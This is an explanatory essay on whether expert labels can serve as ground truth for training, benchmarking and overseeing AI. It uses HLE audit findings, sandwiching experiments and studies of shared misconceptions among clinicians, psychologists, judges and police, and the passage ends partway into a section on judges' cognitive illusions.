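# What counts as ground truth for AI oversight when experts share lay misconceptions

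## Ground truth, expert labels and the oversight of AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and test systems using answers they treat as correct, which researchers call ground truth. Almost anybody can supply these answers for easy questions, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. For questions about medicine, law, science or the safety of AI itself, developers usually turn to experts because they assume experts know better than laypeople, which is mostly true. But research on doctors, judges, police officers and forecasters has found questions on which professionals hold the same false beliefs as the public and agree with one another. Developers who use an answer key written by such professionals will mark a system right for repeating their error and wrong for avoiding it.

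One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that developers use to compare language models, concerned speculative decoding. This technique speeds up a language model by having a fast "draft" model propose the next piece of text and a slower "target" model accept or reject it. The question was what share of proposals the target should accept, on average, if the same model plays both parts. The expert's answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two passes with slightly different arithmetic. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the whole benchmark, changed the answer to exactly 1. The algorithm accepts a proposal t with probability min(1, p(t)/q(t)), where p(t) and q(t) are the target's and draft's probabilities for t, so identical models give an acceptance rate of 1.

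A one-line derivation shows that this label is wrong, and a reader can check it without trusting either expert. Someone could still defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, but the auditors took the question to be about the algorithm. Most labels are harder to check. When a haematologist marks a borderline cell in a bone-marrow image as a plasma cell, nobody can derive the answer. A second haematologist can give another opinion, and a panel can vote. The patient's later course may bear on the diagnosis, though hardly on that one cell. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that a high score against such labels shows agreement with a particular consensus, which is less than most readers of the score assume.

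### Where expert judgment enters

Expert judgment enters earliest in labelled training data, the examples from which a system learns. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous on the authority of an Audubon Society field guide. Its makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were. If a classifier correctly identifies one of the unknown mushrooms as edible, it is scored as wrong, and nothing in the data can reveal that the label is mistaken.

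Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, need an answer key. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how HLE got its key in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions with answers and worked solutions, and could submit only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked as having failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the submissions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of every solution.

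The organisers' own audits put expert disagreement with the public set at 15.4%. Outside reviews found more problems. Zhai and colleagues passed 668 of the 2,500 items as released, revised 1,143 (some only in the worked solution) and left 689 as uncertain. Of the 99 physics questions closely reviewed in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 16 had reference answers that were unphysical or incorrect. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the physics part of HLE. After they corrected the grading and dropped flawed questions, which cut the set from 202 to 116, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. To save labour, they examined only questions that this model failed on every attempt. That is a sensible place to look for wrong reference answers, but such an audit cannot find an error that the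 model and the reference answer share.

For open-ended answers, experts write rubrics that list what a good response should or should not contain. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, has 48,562 such criteria from 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the HealthBench criteria are not formally tied to the hierarchy of medical evidence, so authoritative guidelines may not support a "correct" answer. Some later designs try to add this connection. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians still chose the criteria and their weights, but they had to link every criterion that states a medical claim to at least one traceable source.

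Human feedback works differently. People compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards the ones people preferred. Where a task has no checkable result, such comparisons can also serve as the test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. They argue that where results are hardest to check, human judgment has to serve as the ground truth. They had researchers score proposals, discuss disagreements in pairs and score again, then kept only confident judgments with a clear gap in scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals on which they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The best model in the original study agreed 60% of the time. Some of the initial disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which discussion corrects. Nobody measured whether the preferred proposals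 would have led to better research.

The last point of entry is the final check in experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Such methods are hard to test, because a tester who could check the work would hardly need the method. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed and first tried out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result only at the end. If non-clinicians could get sound medical advice from an unreliable model, and clinicians confirmed that it was sound, the technique might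 also work on tasks that no human has mastered.

The design takes the experts' answers as correct. Bowman and colleagues say that the experts' evaluation "represents an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal" available, and in their own trial they used existing exam answer keys in place of experts. If clinicians and non-clinicians misjudge some risk in the same direction, the non-clinicians steer the model to the familiar wrong figure, the clinicians approve it, and the experiment counts as a success.

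### Consensus, outcomes and two kinds of error

In remote sensing, where the term "ground truth" has been in use since the 1960s, it meant information measured directly on the ground, as opposed to someone's interpretation of an image taken from far away. Machine learning uses the term more loosely, for the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system, wherever those answers came from. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, including measurements, by choosing instruments, categories and cut-offs. Even if that is so, one can still ask whether a given set of answers came from people's opinions or from measuring the world.

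Expert consensus is the answer that most qualified people in a field give, whether they reach it by vote, by discussion or through a guideline. Outcome data are records of what later happened or what an instrument measured, obtained without asking an expert to judge the case. Examples include whether a patient was alive after five years and whether a forecast event took place. The distinction is not always clear. A pathologist has to interpret a biopsy, for example, and pathologists reading breast biopsies agree with the reference diagnosis only about three-quarters of the time.

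Experts' answers can miss the truth in two ways. Random error scatters in all directions and shrinks when many judgments go into an average. Systematic error leans the same way across people or cases, and averaging leaves it where it was. The arithmetic is short. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity whose true value is t, and expert i answers t + b + eᵢ. Here b is a lean that all of them share, and eᵢ is that expert's own scatter, independent of the others' and zero on average, with variance σ². The expected squared error of the panel's average is

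b² + σ²/n.

Adding experts to a panel drives the error from individual variation towards zero but does not reduce the error they share. Suppose the true chance of a disease is 10%, and doctors' estimates centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 100 doctors will be very stable, landing within a few points of 50%, but it will be about 40 points too high.

Majority votes behave similarly. On a yes-or-no question where each expert independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time on a panel of 11 and about 98% of the time on a panel of 101. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time on the smaller panel and about 98% of the time on the larger one.

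Agreement statistics therefore help estimate σ, the spread of expert judgments, but not b, the bias experts share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to AI answers. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Individual leniency or harshness explained 2.4% of the variance in marks, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. These figures all describe spread, so a bias common to all 186 physicians would not show up in them. Högberg and colleagues argue that an expert is not an "oracle" or a neutral "sensor", on the ground that doctors contradict one another and their own earlier readings. Their argument has the same limit, because a perfectly consistent panel could still share a bias.

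### What a shared misconception is, and what it is not

A shared misconception is a false belief that experts and laypeople both hold, or a judgment that both groups bias in the same direction. This kind of systematic error is harder to catch because the outsiders who might have caught the expert's mistake lean the same way. The HLE answer on speculative decoding is not an example, because laypeople have no view on the matter and the expert's error seems to have come from specialist knowledge of graphics chips.

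Ordinary disagreement is easy to tell apart from a shared misconception because the experts visibly split, but it is harder to know what their agreement means. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01). These physicians agreed about as often where the medicine was uncertain as where it was clear, at least when marking AI answers, so their agreement did not show that the medicine was settled.

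Ignorance produces a different pattern of errors from a shared misconception. People who guess on a four-option question will be right about a quarter of the time, with their errors spread over the other options. People who share a misconception tend to choose the same wrong option and can score well below chance. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses this clustering to check its answer key. Eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers, and at least five of them chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of the questions. The reasoning is that if another option had been equally valid, chemists who missed the labelled answer would have converged on it. This is a fair check for badly written questions, but a shared misconception would produce the same convergence, so telling the two apart requires evidence other than the chemists' votes. ChemExplain has that evidence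 in its source papers, but many expert-labelled datasets have nothing comparable.

People can legitimately differ in values without either side holding a false belief. Physicians may want an AI system to send more people to the emergency department than those people would choose for themselves, even when both groups have the odds right. No measurement could show either side to be wrong. The distinction matters in practice because rubrics mix value judgments with factual claims. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench criteria, and the majority vote classified about 70% as normative, meaning that they depend on what a good answer ought to do. The models agreed with each other only moderately.

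### Three meanings of "expert"

A person can count as an expert by holding a credential, being recognised by peers, or performing measurably better than other people at the task. Builders of AI datasets rely mostly on credentials, which are easy to verify. HLE's reviewers needed a graduate degree in their field. For the audits behind the 15.4% figure, the organisers recruited students at top American universities, and they still reported the result as a rate of "expert disagreement". Developers rely on recognition when they prefer labels from elite hospitals, a habit that Högberg and colleagues mention. Performance is used least often because it takes work to measure. *ChemExplain* does report that one of its chemists scored 94.1% on questions from his own domain.

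Credentials, reputation and performance usually go together. A licensed surgeon whom colleagues respect should also be better at surgery than a layperson. The dispute over ground truth concerns cases where a qualified and respected professional does no better than a layperson on a particular judgment. Testing for such cases can be circular, because measuring performance requires correct answers. If those answers come from the people with credentials and reputations, the test can only confirm that they agree with each other.

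### Four views and where they part

Some hold that expert agreement is the best ground truth available, and that the way to fix its faults is to add more experts and improve the procedures for reaching agreement. Others hold that measured outcomes should take precedence over expert opinion wherever they exist. A third group would let experts set the standard only after testing them on questions from their own field whose answers the tester already knows, and would give more weight to those who do well. A fourth group would design oversight to tolerate expert error, so that a system's safety never depends on one set of human answers being right.

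These views overlap a good deal. Hardly anyone would keep a consensus that a sound measurement has refuted, or throw out a guideline because of one odd result. They differ on when outcome data should override a consensus, since the records may have gaps, cover only some of the cases, or measure something other than what matters.

They also disagree about what to do when no outcome can settle the question, as with the merits of a research proposal that nobody will carry out. Those who trust agreement can still convene a panel, but those who put outcomes first have no result to check. Testing experts on questions with known answers helps only if their skill carries over to questions that can't be checked. People who want oversight to work despite expert error have to explain how anyone would notice that it had failed.

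## How clinicians misjudge the probability of disease

Doctors constantly judge how likely a disease is, usually without putting a number on it. Medical researchers have published these probabilities for many common situations, so doctors' estimates can be checked without relying on other doctors' estimates. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for 553 primary care practitioners in the United States: 290 residents (doctors in training), 202 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

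### Four patients

Each practitioner read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before any test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A 35-year-old smoker with a cough, a fever and worsening breathlessness had a chest X-ray for pneumonia. A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors had a routine mammogram. A 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain had an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood flow to the heart muscle). A 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain had a urine culture for infection.

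| Case | Published evidence | All practitioners (median) | Residents | Attending physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| after negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| after negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
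| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| after negative stress test | 0.43–2.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| after positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 77.5% | 90% |
| after negative culture | 0–0.11% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every median estimate is above the evidence range. The median practitioner put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, but fewer than one in ten women with a positive result have cancer. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 80%, so at least three-quarters of the practitioners gave a figure more than three times the top of the evidence range.

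Seniority made little difference. The residents had a median of 1.5 years in practice and the other practitioners 11 years. Attending physicians came somewhat closer to the evidence on breast cancer and heart disease but were further off on pneumonia before the X-ray and on infection after a positive culture. Many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker, and Morgan and colleagues think this may have raised the practitioners' estimates.

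### The neglected base rate

Morgan and colleagues also asked a question that did not describe a patient. In the question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% (everyone with the disease tests positive) and a specificity of 95% (95% of people without the disease test negative). Respondents were asked for the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease.

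Imagine testing 1,000 people. One has the disease and tests positive. Of the other 999, 5% test positive anyway, which is about 50 people. That makes about 51 positive results, only one of them from a person who is ill, so the chance is about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(disease | positive) = (1.00 × 0.001) / (1.00 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02.

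The median answer was 95%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it ignores the base rate, or how common the disease is. People who answer 95% know that 95% of healthy people test negative, and they mistake that figure for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease.

Neglect of the base rate may not fully explain these errors. Practitioners also estimated the chance of disease after a negative result. Their median answer was 5%, but the correct answer is 0% however common the disease is, because this test catches every case. Both this error and the one about a positive result would make sense if practitioners read the specificity figure as "the test is right 95% of the time".

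Physicians have been getting this question wrong for decades. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published physicians' answers in 1978, Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014, and Morgan and colleagues describe the response in their own survey as identical. *Explaining computation of predictive values* recounts an early mammography study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive screening result at 70–80%, when the correct figure was 7.8%. For *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues put the 1-in-1,000 question to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and again got medians of 95% and 5%.

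Many clinicians, though not all, misjudge the probability of disease from a test result. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies, 13 of which reported how many participants worked out the right probability from the figures supplied. The share who did so ranged from 0% to 61% across those 13 studies. Most participants overestimated the chance of disease after a positive result.

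### A wrong start or wrong updating

A practitioner can reach 50% after a positive mammogram by starting too high or by making too much of the result. To separate the two, Morgan and colleagues worked backwards from each person's answers to a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. The odds are p/(1 − p), so

imputed likelihood ratio = odds after the test ÷ odds before the test.

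Someone who estimates a 5% chance of cancer before the mammogram and 50% after a positive one has moved the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 19. Published evidence puts the true ratio between 13 and 33, so this person gave the result about the right weight, and their whole error came from the starting estimate. If they had started at 0.3%, the same ratio would have taken them to about 5%, well inside the evidence-based range for the probability after a positive result.

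For the stress test, by contrast, most of the error comes from updating too much on the result. Going from 10% to 70% multiplies the odds by 21, but the evidence supports multiplying them by only 2 to 2.7. A person who started at 10% and gave the result its proper weight would reach 23% at most. Lowering the starting estimate to 4.4%, the top of the evidence range, while still multiplying the odds by 21 would give 49%.

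Those two examples use the median answers. When Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each person, the median was 21.0 for a positive stress test and 44.3 for a positive mammogram, so many practitioners overweighted the mammogram as well. The median for a negative mammogram was 1.0, which means the typical practitioner did not lower the estimate at all, although the evidence supports dividing the odds by at least four. Ratios for the urine culture matched the evidence, and those for the chest X-ray came fairly close. Morgan and colleagues warn that this apparent accuracy may be an artefact, since people who start at 80% have little room to raise their estimate. They attribute most of the overestimation to starting estimates, which were too high in all four cases.

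### Where the correct answers came from

Experts also produced the evidence ranges. Morgan and colleagues looked first for recent systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Where they found none, they used studies that guidelines commonly cite. The physicians who oversaw the survey then reviewed the figures and resolved questions by consensus. The ranges after testing follow from the starting ranges by Bayes' rule. For pneumonia, a starting range of 25–42% and a likelihood ratio of 2.57 give 46–65%.

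This answer key also comes from an expert panel, although its members interpreted published measurements instead of giving their own impressions of a case. How well the key serves as ground truth varies by question. Anyone can derive the 2% answer. The mammography range depends on published data, but it would have to be more than five times too low for the median estimate to be correct. The urinary case depends partly on a definition. Doctors now class bacteria in the urine without symptoms as "asymptomatic bacteriuria", separate from infection, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that this change may explain some of the high estimates. A practitioner who answered 80% after a positive culture may have been right about the presence of bacteria but using the old definition of infection.

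Ataç and colleagues took their reference answers from guidelines, and at least one looks wrong. They put the chance of infection for a patient with suspected COVID-19 at 45–56% before a PCR swab test and 0.04% after a negative result. For the chance to fall that far, the test would have to miss no more than about one infected person in 2,000, but swab tests in ordinary use miss far more. The physicians' median estimate of 50% after a negative test was probably much too high, but comparing it with 0.04% almost certainly overstates their error.

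### Do laypeople and language models make the same errors?

Morgan and colleagues had no lay comparison group, so their survey alone cannot show that laypeople share the error.

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports how 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical undergraduates answered eight problems like the 1-in-1,000 question. Participants rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4. The rating counted as positive if the answer was correct and negative if it was wrong, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a wrong guess. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores were negative for 70% of the physicians and 73% of the students.

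This is weaker evidence for a shared error than it may seem. Hefter and colleagues tested only 30 physicians, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for physicians over students. The students were also not typical laypeople, because psychology students learn statistics. And the scores record only whether an answer was wrong, not the direction or size of the error.

Specialists and senior physicians scored better than residents in this study (−0.15 against −1.24), but the groups had 19 and 11 people. Whiting and colleagues found mixed results on whether experience helps. In two studies, qualified doctors did no better than medical students, and in another, newly qualified doctors were right more often than experienced ones (29% against 15%).

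One experiment compared 81 doctors with 81 patients on problems about three medical tests. The doctors were more accurate, but the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for numerical skill. That fits the idea that medical training adds little to this kind of reasoning, though doctors as a group may still have an advantage over the public.

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 100 times on each question from Morgan and colleagues' survey. On some questions, GPT-4's errors nearly matched the clinicians' in both direction and size. After a positive stress test, GPT-4's median estimate was 69% and the clinicians' was 70%, when the true figure was at most 11%. Both gave 95% for pneumonia after a positive X-ray. GPT-4 did worse than the clinicians on the urinary case, giving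 90% after a positive culture when they gave 80%. Rodman and colleagues point out that the question described the case as a urinary infection, and that some clinicians, unlike GPT-4, did not accept that description.

GPT-4 did not share the clinicians' errors on some other questions. It put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 8%, which is within the range supported by evidence, while the clinicians had said 50%. It also answered the 1-in-1,000 question correctly.

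If these clinicians had to grade GPT-4's answers from memory and judged each number by its distance from their own, they would approve the badly wrong 69% for the stress test and reject the correct 8% for the mammogram, though nobody has run this experiment.

GPT-4's answers were also more consistent than the clinicians', though they were no more accurate on the positive stress test. The middle half of GPT-4's estimates for that test fell between 65% and 70%, compared with 50% to 90% for the clinicians.

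Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the same cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. Its estimates resembled GPT-4's except on the stress test, where they were closer to the evidence. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current models may share fewer of the clinicians' errors, or different ones.

More recent work has tested smaller open models against real patients' outcomes. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, used intensive-care records to test how models revise their estimates of the risk that a patient will need a ventilator. Their main model raised its estimate by 45 percentage points on average when they altered a patient's breathing measurements to show a strong decline, but lowered it by only 26 points when they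 showed a matching improvement. The practitioners who did not lower their estimates after a negative mammogram made a similar error, but Zeng and Zhang tested no clinicians, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

### Stating a probability and acting on it

One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". There is a serious argument for this view, because whether to treat someone depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as on the chance of disease. A doctor might weigh these sensibly without being able to put a number on either.

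Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, express this as a rule. If p is the chance of disease, treatment is worthwhile when

(cost of leaving a sick patient untreated) ÷ (cost of treating a healthy one) > (1 − p) ÷ p,

where each cost is the extra harm from making the wrong choice. For the pneumonia patient with a negative X-ray, p is 10–19%, so the right-hand side lies between about 4 and 9. In the survey, 72.5% of practitioners would have given her antibiotics. If missing a pneumonia is ten times as bad as prescribing antibiotics needlessly, they were right, even though their median estimate of 50% was far too high. Nixon and colleagues reanalysed the survey along these lines and suggest that clinicians' stated probabilities may already include the cost of missing a disease.

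This could account for some of the inflated estimates, but it does not explain the 95% answer to the 1-in-1,000 question, which involves no patient and no treatment. Some of the intended treatments were also hard to defend. After a positive culture, 71% of practitioners would have given antibiotics to the man with foul-smelling urine. Nixon and colleagues consider a similar case, a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. They recommend waiting, because treating her would make sense only if undertreatment were about 16 times as bad as overtreatment.

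Even if the suggestion is right, it creates a problem for anyone who uses clinicians' estimates as labels. A doctor who says "50%" and means "likely enough to treat" is stating a value judgment as a probability. Records of what doctors do, such as whom they test for a heart attack, avoid that particular confusion.

### Natural frequencies

Clinicians do much better when the same information comes as counts of people, a format that psychologists call natural frequencies. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* gives the standard mammography example. Of 10,000 women who attend screening, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. So of the 1,030 women who test positive, 7.8% have cancer. Counts help because they keep the base rate in view and leave less arithmetic to do.

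Clinicians can estimate the probability of disease much more accurately when they receive the information as natural frequencies, which are counts of people, instead of percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that 24 experienced physicians used percentages to estimate the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. Of another 24 physicians who received natural frequencies, 16 answered correctly. In a separate study, 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved a mammography problem stated in probabilities, and 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites that result to argue that such errors come mainly from how the information is presented, not from a general inability to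 reason about probability.

If so, base-rate neglect is more like a misreading that certain numbers tend to cause than a fixed false belief. It still biases the answers of anyone who works from percentages, which remain a common way to report test accuracy.

The format may also affect treatment. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* reports a randomised trial in which doctors who saw natural frequencies or a graph were more likely to calculate the right probability than those who saw the usual test characteristics or a more traditional chart. They were also more likely to choose active treatment, apparently because they had calculated the probability correctly. The patient was hypothetical, but the result is evidence that doctors' stated probabilities have some bearing on their decisions.

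Natural frequencies do much less to correct a wrong starting estimate, which was the larger problem in Morgan and colleagues' survey. A doctor who believes that 5 in 100 symptom-free women of 45 have breast cancer can convert that belief into counts, do the arithmetic correctly and still arrive at about 50%. That doctor needs the correct base rate. Morgan and colleagues note that starting estimates were more accurate for cardiac ischaemia than for the other conditions, and that it is one of the few diseases with a well-tested calculator.

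## Shared errors among judges, police and expert witnesses

Doctors who misjudge the chance of a disease see later test results for some of their patients, but judges and police officers get fewer corrections. A judge who believes a mistaken witness, or a detective who takes an honest suspect for a liar, may never find out. Psychologists have surveyed both professions about memory and lying, and legal scholars have run experiments on how judges reason. Several of these studies include laypeople, unlike Morgan and colleagues' survey of clinicians.

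### Beliefs about memory

*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) reports that mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in about 75% of 312 American convictions overturned by DNA evidence. Courts sometimes ask psychologists to explain how such mistakes happen, on the assumption that psychologists understand memory. Svein Magnussen and Annika Melinder tested that assumption on 858 licensed Norwegian psychologists, who knew no more about eyewitness memory than judges or laypeople did. A substantial minority of the psychologists held beliefs that research does not support.

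Most psychologists do not study memory, and those who testify in court may know little more about it than those who don't. Jarrett (2014), in *Can psychologist and psychiatrist expert witnesses be trusted*, describes a Norwegian study in which Melinder and Magnussen compared 115 psychologists and psychiatrists who had been expert witnesses with 819 who never had. On 12 statements about memory, the expert witnesses averaged 6.68 correct answers and the others 6.49. The expert witnesses did slightly better on points close to clinical practice, such as the lower reliability of children's recall. The Norwegian results may not be unusually poor, since French court experts did worse on seven of the similar questions that Dodier, Melinder and colleagues (2019) asked them in *Psychologists and psychiatrists in court*.

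The people who hear this testimony start with a similar level of knowledge. In surveys that Wise and colleagues review, 160 American judges averaged 55% on a 14-question test about eyewitnesses, and 157 Norwegian judges averaged 63% on a modified version. Judges' years of experience made no difference in either country. American police officers averaged 56% in departments that had reformed their eyewitness procedures and 52% in departments that hadn't.

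Questionnaires may not predict what people do in a real case. Wise and colleagues think the surveys overstate what professionals know, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. They also cite a study in which people's answers about eyewitness memory did not predict how they judged a witness's accuracy.

Many people think that the mind can repress a traumatic experience so thoroughly that the person cannot recall it until something, often therapy, brings it back. Psychologists have disagreed about this for decades, and clinicians and memory scientists argued over it in the 1990s. In *Are the “Memory Wars” Over?*, Patihis and colleagues compared several groups to see whether the dispute had ended. Mainstream clinicians believed in repression less than clinicians had in the 1990s, but research-oriented psychologists and memory experts were still more sceptical than practitioners.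 Undergraduates believed in it at high rates.

Penny Radcliffe and Lawrence Patihis later surveyed 717 people in the United Kingdom: 419 members of the public, 150 judges and lawyers, and 148 mental health professionals. *Misunderstandings about memory in trauma cases risk wrongful convictions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) gives the shares who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Public | Legal professionals | Mental health professionals |
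|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic memories are often repressed | 90.4% | 78.7% | 83.7% |
| Memory changes over time | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| People can develop false memories of abuse | 63.6% | 75.8% | 67.1% |

The professionals were somewhat more sceptical than the public, but a large majority in every group believed in repression. Respondents chose to take part, and the researchers recruited the public and the professionals through different channels, so a ten-point gap between groups may be only weak evidence that their beliefs differ.

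Whether belief in repression counts as a shared misconception depends on who the experts are. Mental health professionals are licensed and treat traumatised people, while memory researchers run experiments but cannot traumatise volunteers to see what they forget. If a developer asked therapists to label answers about repression, the therapists would probably agree strongly with one another, and the public would mostly accept their labels. A panel of memory researchers would reject many of them.

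### Beliefs about lying

Researchers can check beliefs about lying more directly, because in an experiment they can tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth. They then know which statements are false and can measure whether liars behave differently. Experiments have found that looking away is not a sign of deceit, yet the most popular belief about lying is that liars avoid eye contact. In a survey of 2,320 people in 58 countries, 64% said so. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) cites both findings and adds that people, including trained police officers, detect lies at about chance level.

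Strömwall and Granhag (2003), in *How To Detect Deception?*, surveyed 104 police officers, 158 prosecutors and 261 judges in Sweden. Most of the police officers believed that liars look away more than honest people do. Most also believed that liars move more, although experiments often find that they move less. All three professions thought that an interviewer is better placed to spot a lie than someone watching the interview on video, but research suggests the opposite.

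Bogaard and colleagues compared 95 Dutch detectives and interrogators, who had an average of 22 years of experience, with 104 undergraduates. They first asked an open question about good cues for detecting lies. Looking away was the specific behaviour both groups mentioned most often, but 51.9% of the students mentioned it, compared with 23.2% of the police. The officers more often named contradictions in a person's story (31.6% against 8.7%), a cue with some evidence behind it. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that Dutch interrogation training, which teaches officers not to judge credibility from behaviour, may explain why the police listed fewer behavioural cues.

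They then asked about specific features of what people say. For 13 of these features, research had found a real difference between liars and truth-tellers. As a group, the police tended toward the right answer on eight of the 13 and the students on five. Yet the average officer was no more likely than the average student to give the right answer, getting 38% of the 13 right against the student's 40%. Officers chose "don't know" more than three times as often, and the group comparison left those answers out, so it showed only that the officers who gave an answer did better than the students.

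*Beliefs, confidence, and attribution bias regarding deception cues* (2025) reports that 124 police officers and 182 laypeople held similarly inaccurate beliefs about the signs of lying. The researchers used a Bayesian analysis because it can provide evidence that two groups do not differ, which is stronger than failing to find a difference. Participants expected strangers to look away and shift posture when lying more than they expected it of themselves or people close to them, so what people notice when they themselves lie probably does not sustain the belief.

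The surveys are fairly good evidence of a shared misconception about eye contact. They are weaker evidence that police know nothing special about lying, partly because the surveys scored answers differently. Strömwall and Granhag counted it as an error to believe that liars are less consistent from one statement to the next, while Bogaard and colleagues counted it as correct to believe that liars contradict themselves more. The first belief concerns successive statements and the second concerns the content of an account, but an officer who simply believed that liars contradict themselves would be marked wrong in the Swedish survey and right in the Dutch one. Even where researchers know who lied, somebody has to decide how many studies must find a cue before it counts as a sign of lying. Bogaard and colleagues set this threshold at about two-thirds for many of their cues.

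Rost's *When Cops, Robbers, and College Students Watch People Tug Their Earlobes* describes a study in which Aldert Vrij and Gün Semin asked detectives, patrol officers, customs officers, prison guards, students and prisoners multiple-choice questions about 16 nonverbal cues to deception. The prisoners gave the most accurate answers, although 93% of the professionals said they had considerable experience of detecting deception. Evidence linked some of the cues to lying, such as a higher voice, slower speech and fewer leg movements. Others, such as looking away and touching oneself, were only popularly believed to be signs of lying.

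Vrij and Semin suggested that prisoners often encounter lies and then find out whether they judged them correctly, and that mistakes have worse consequences for them. An officer who disbelieves an honest traveller seldom learns of the mistake, and researchers on expertise consider such feedback essential for learning from experience. The explanation is plausible, though prisoners may also have learned from telling lies themselves. The questionnaire measured knowledge of cues rather than skill at catching liars. Still, anyone who chose judges of deception by credentials would have passed over the group that knew these cues best.

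### Five illusions and 167 judges

Few judges have studied the psychology of witnesses and liars, but weighing evidence and setting damages are part of their job. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 United States federal magistrate judges for five "cognitive illusions", patterns of fact that reliably mislead people's judgment. All five had a significant effect on the judges.

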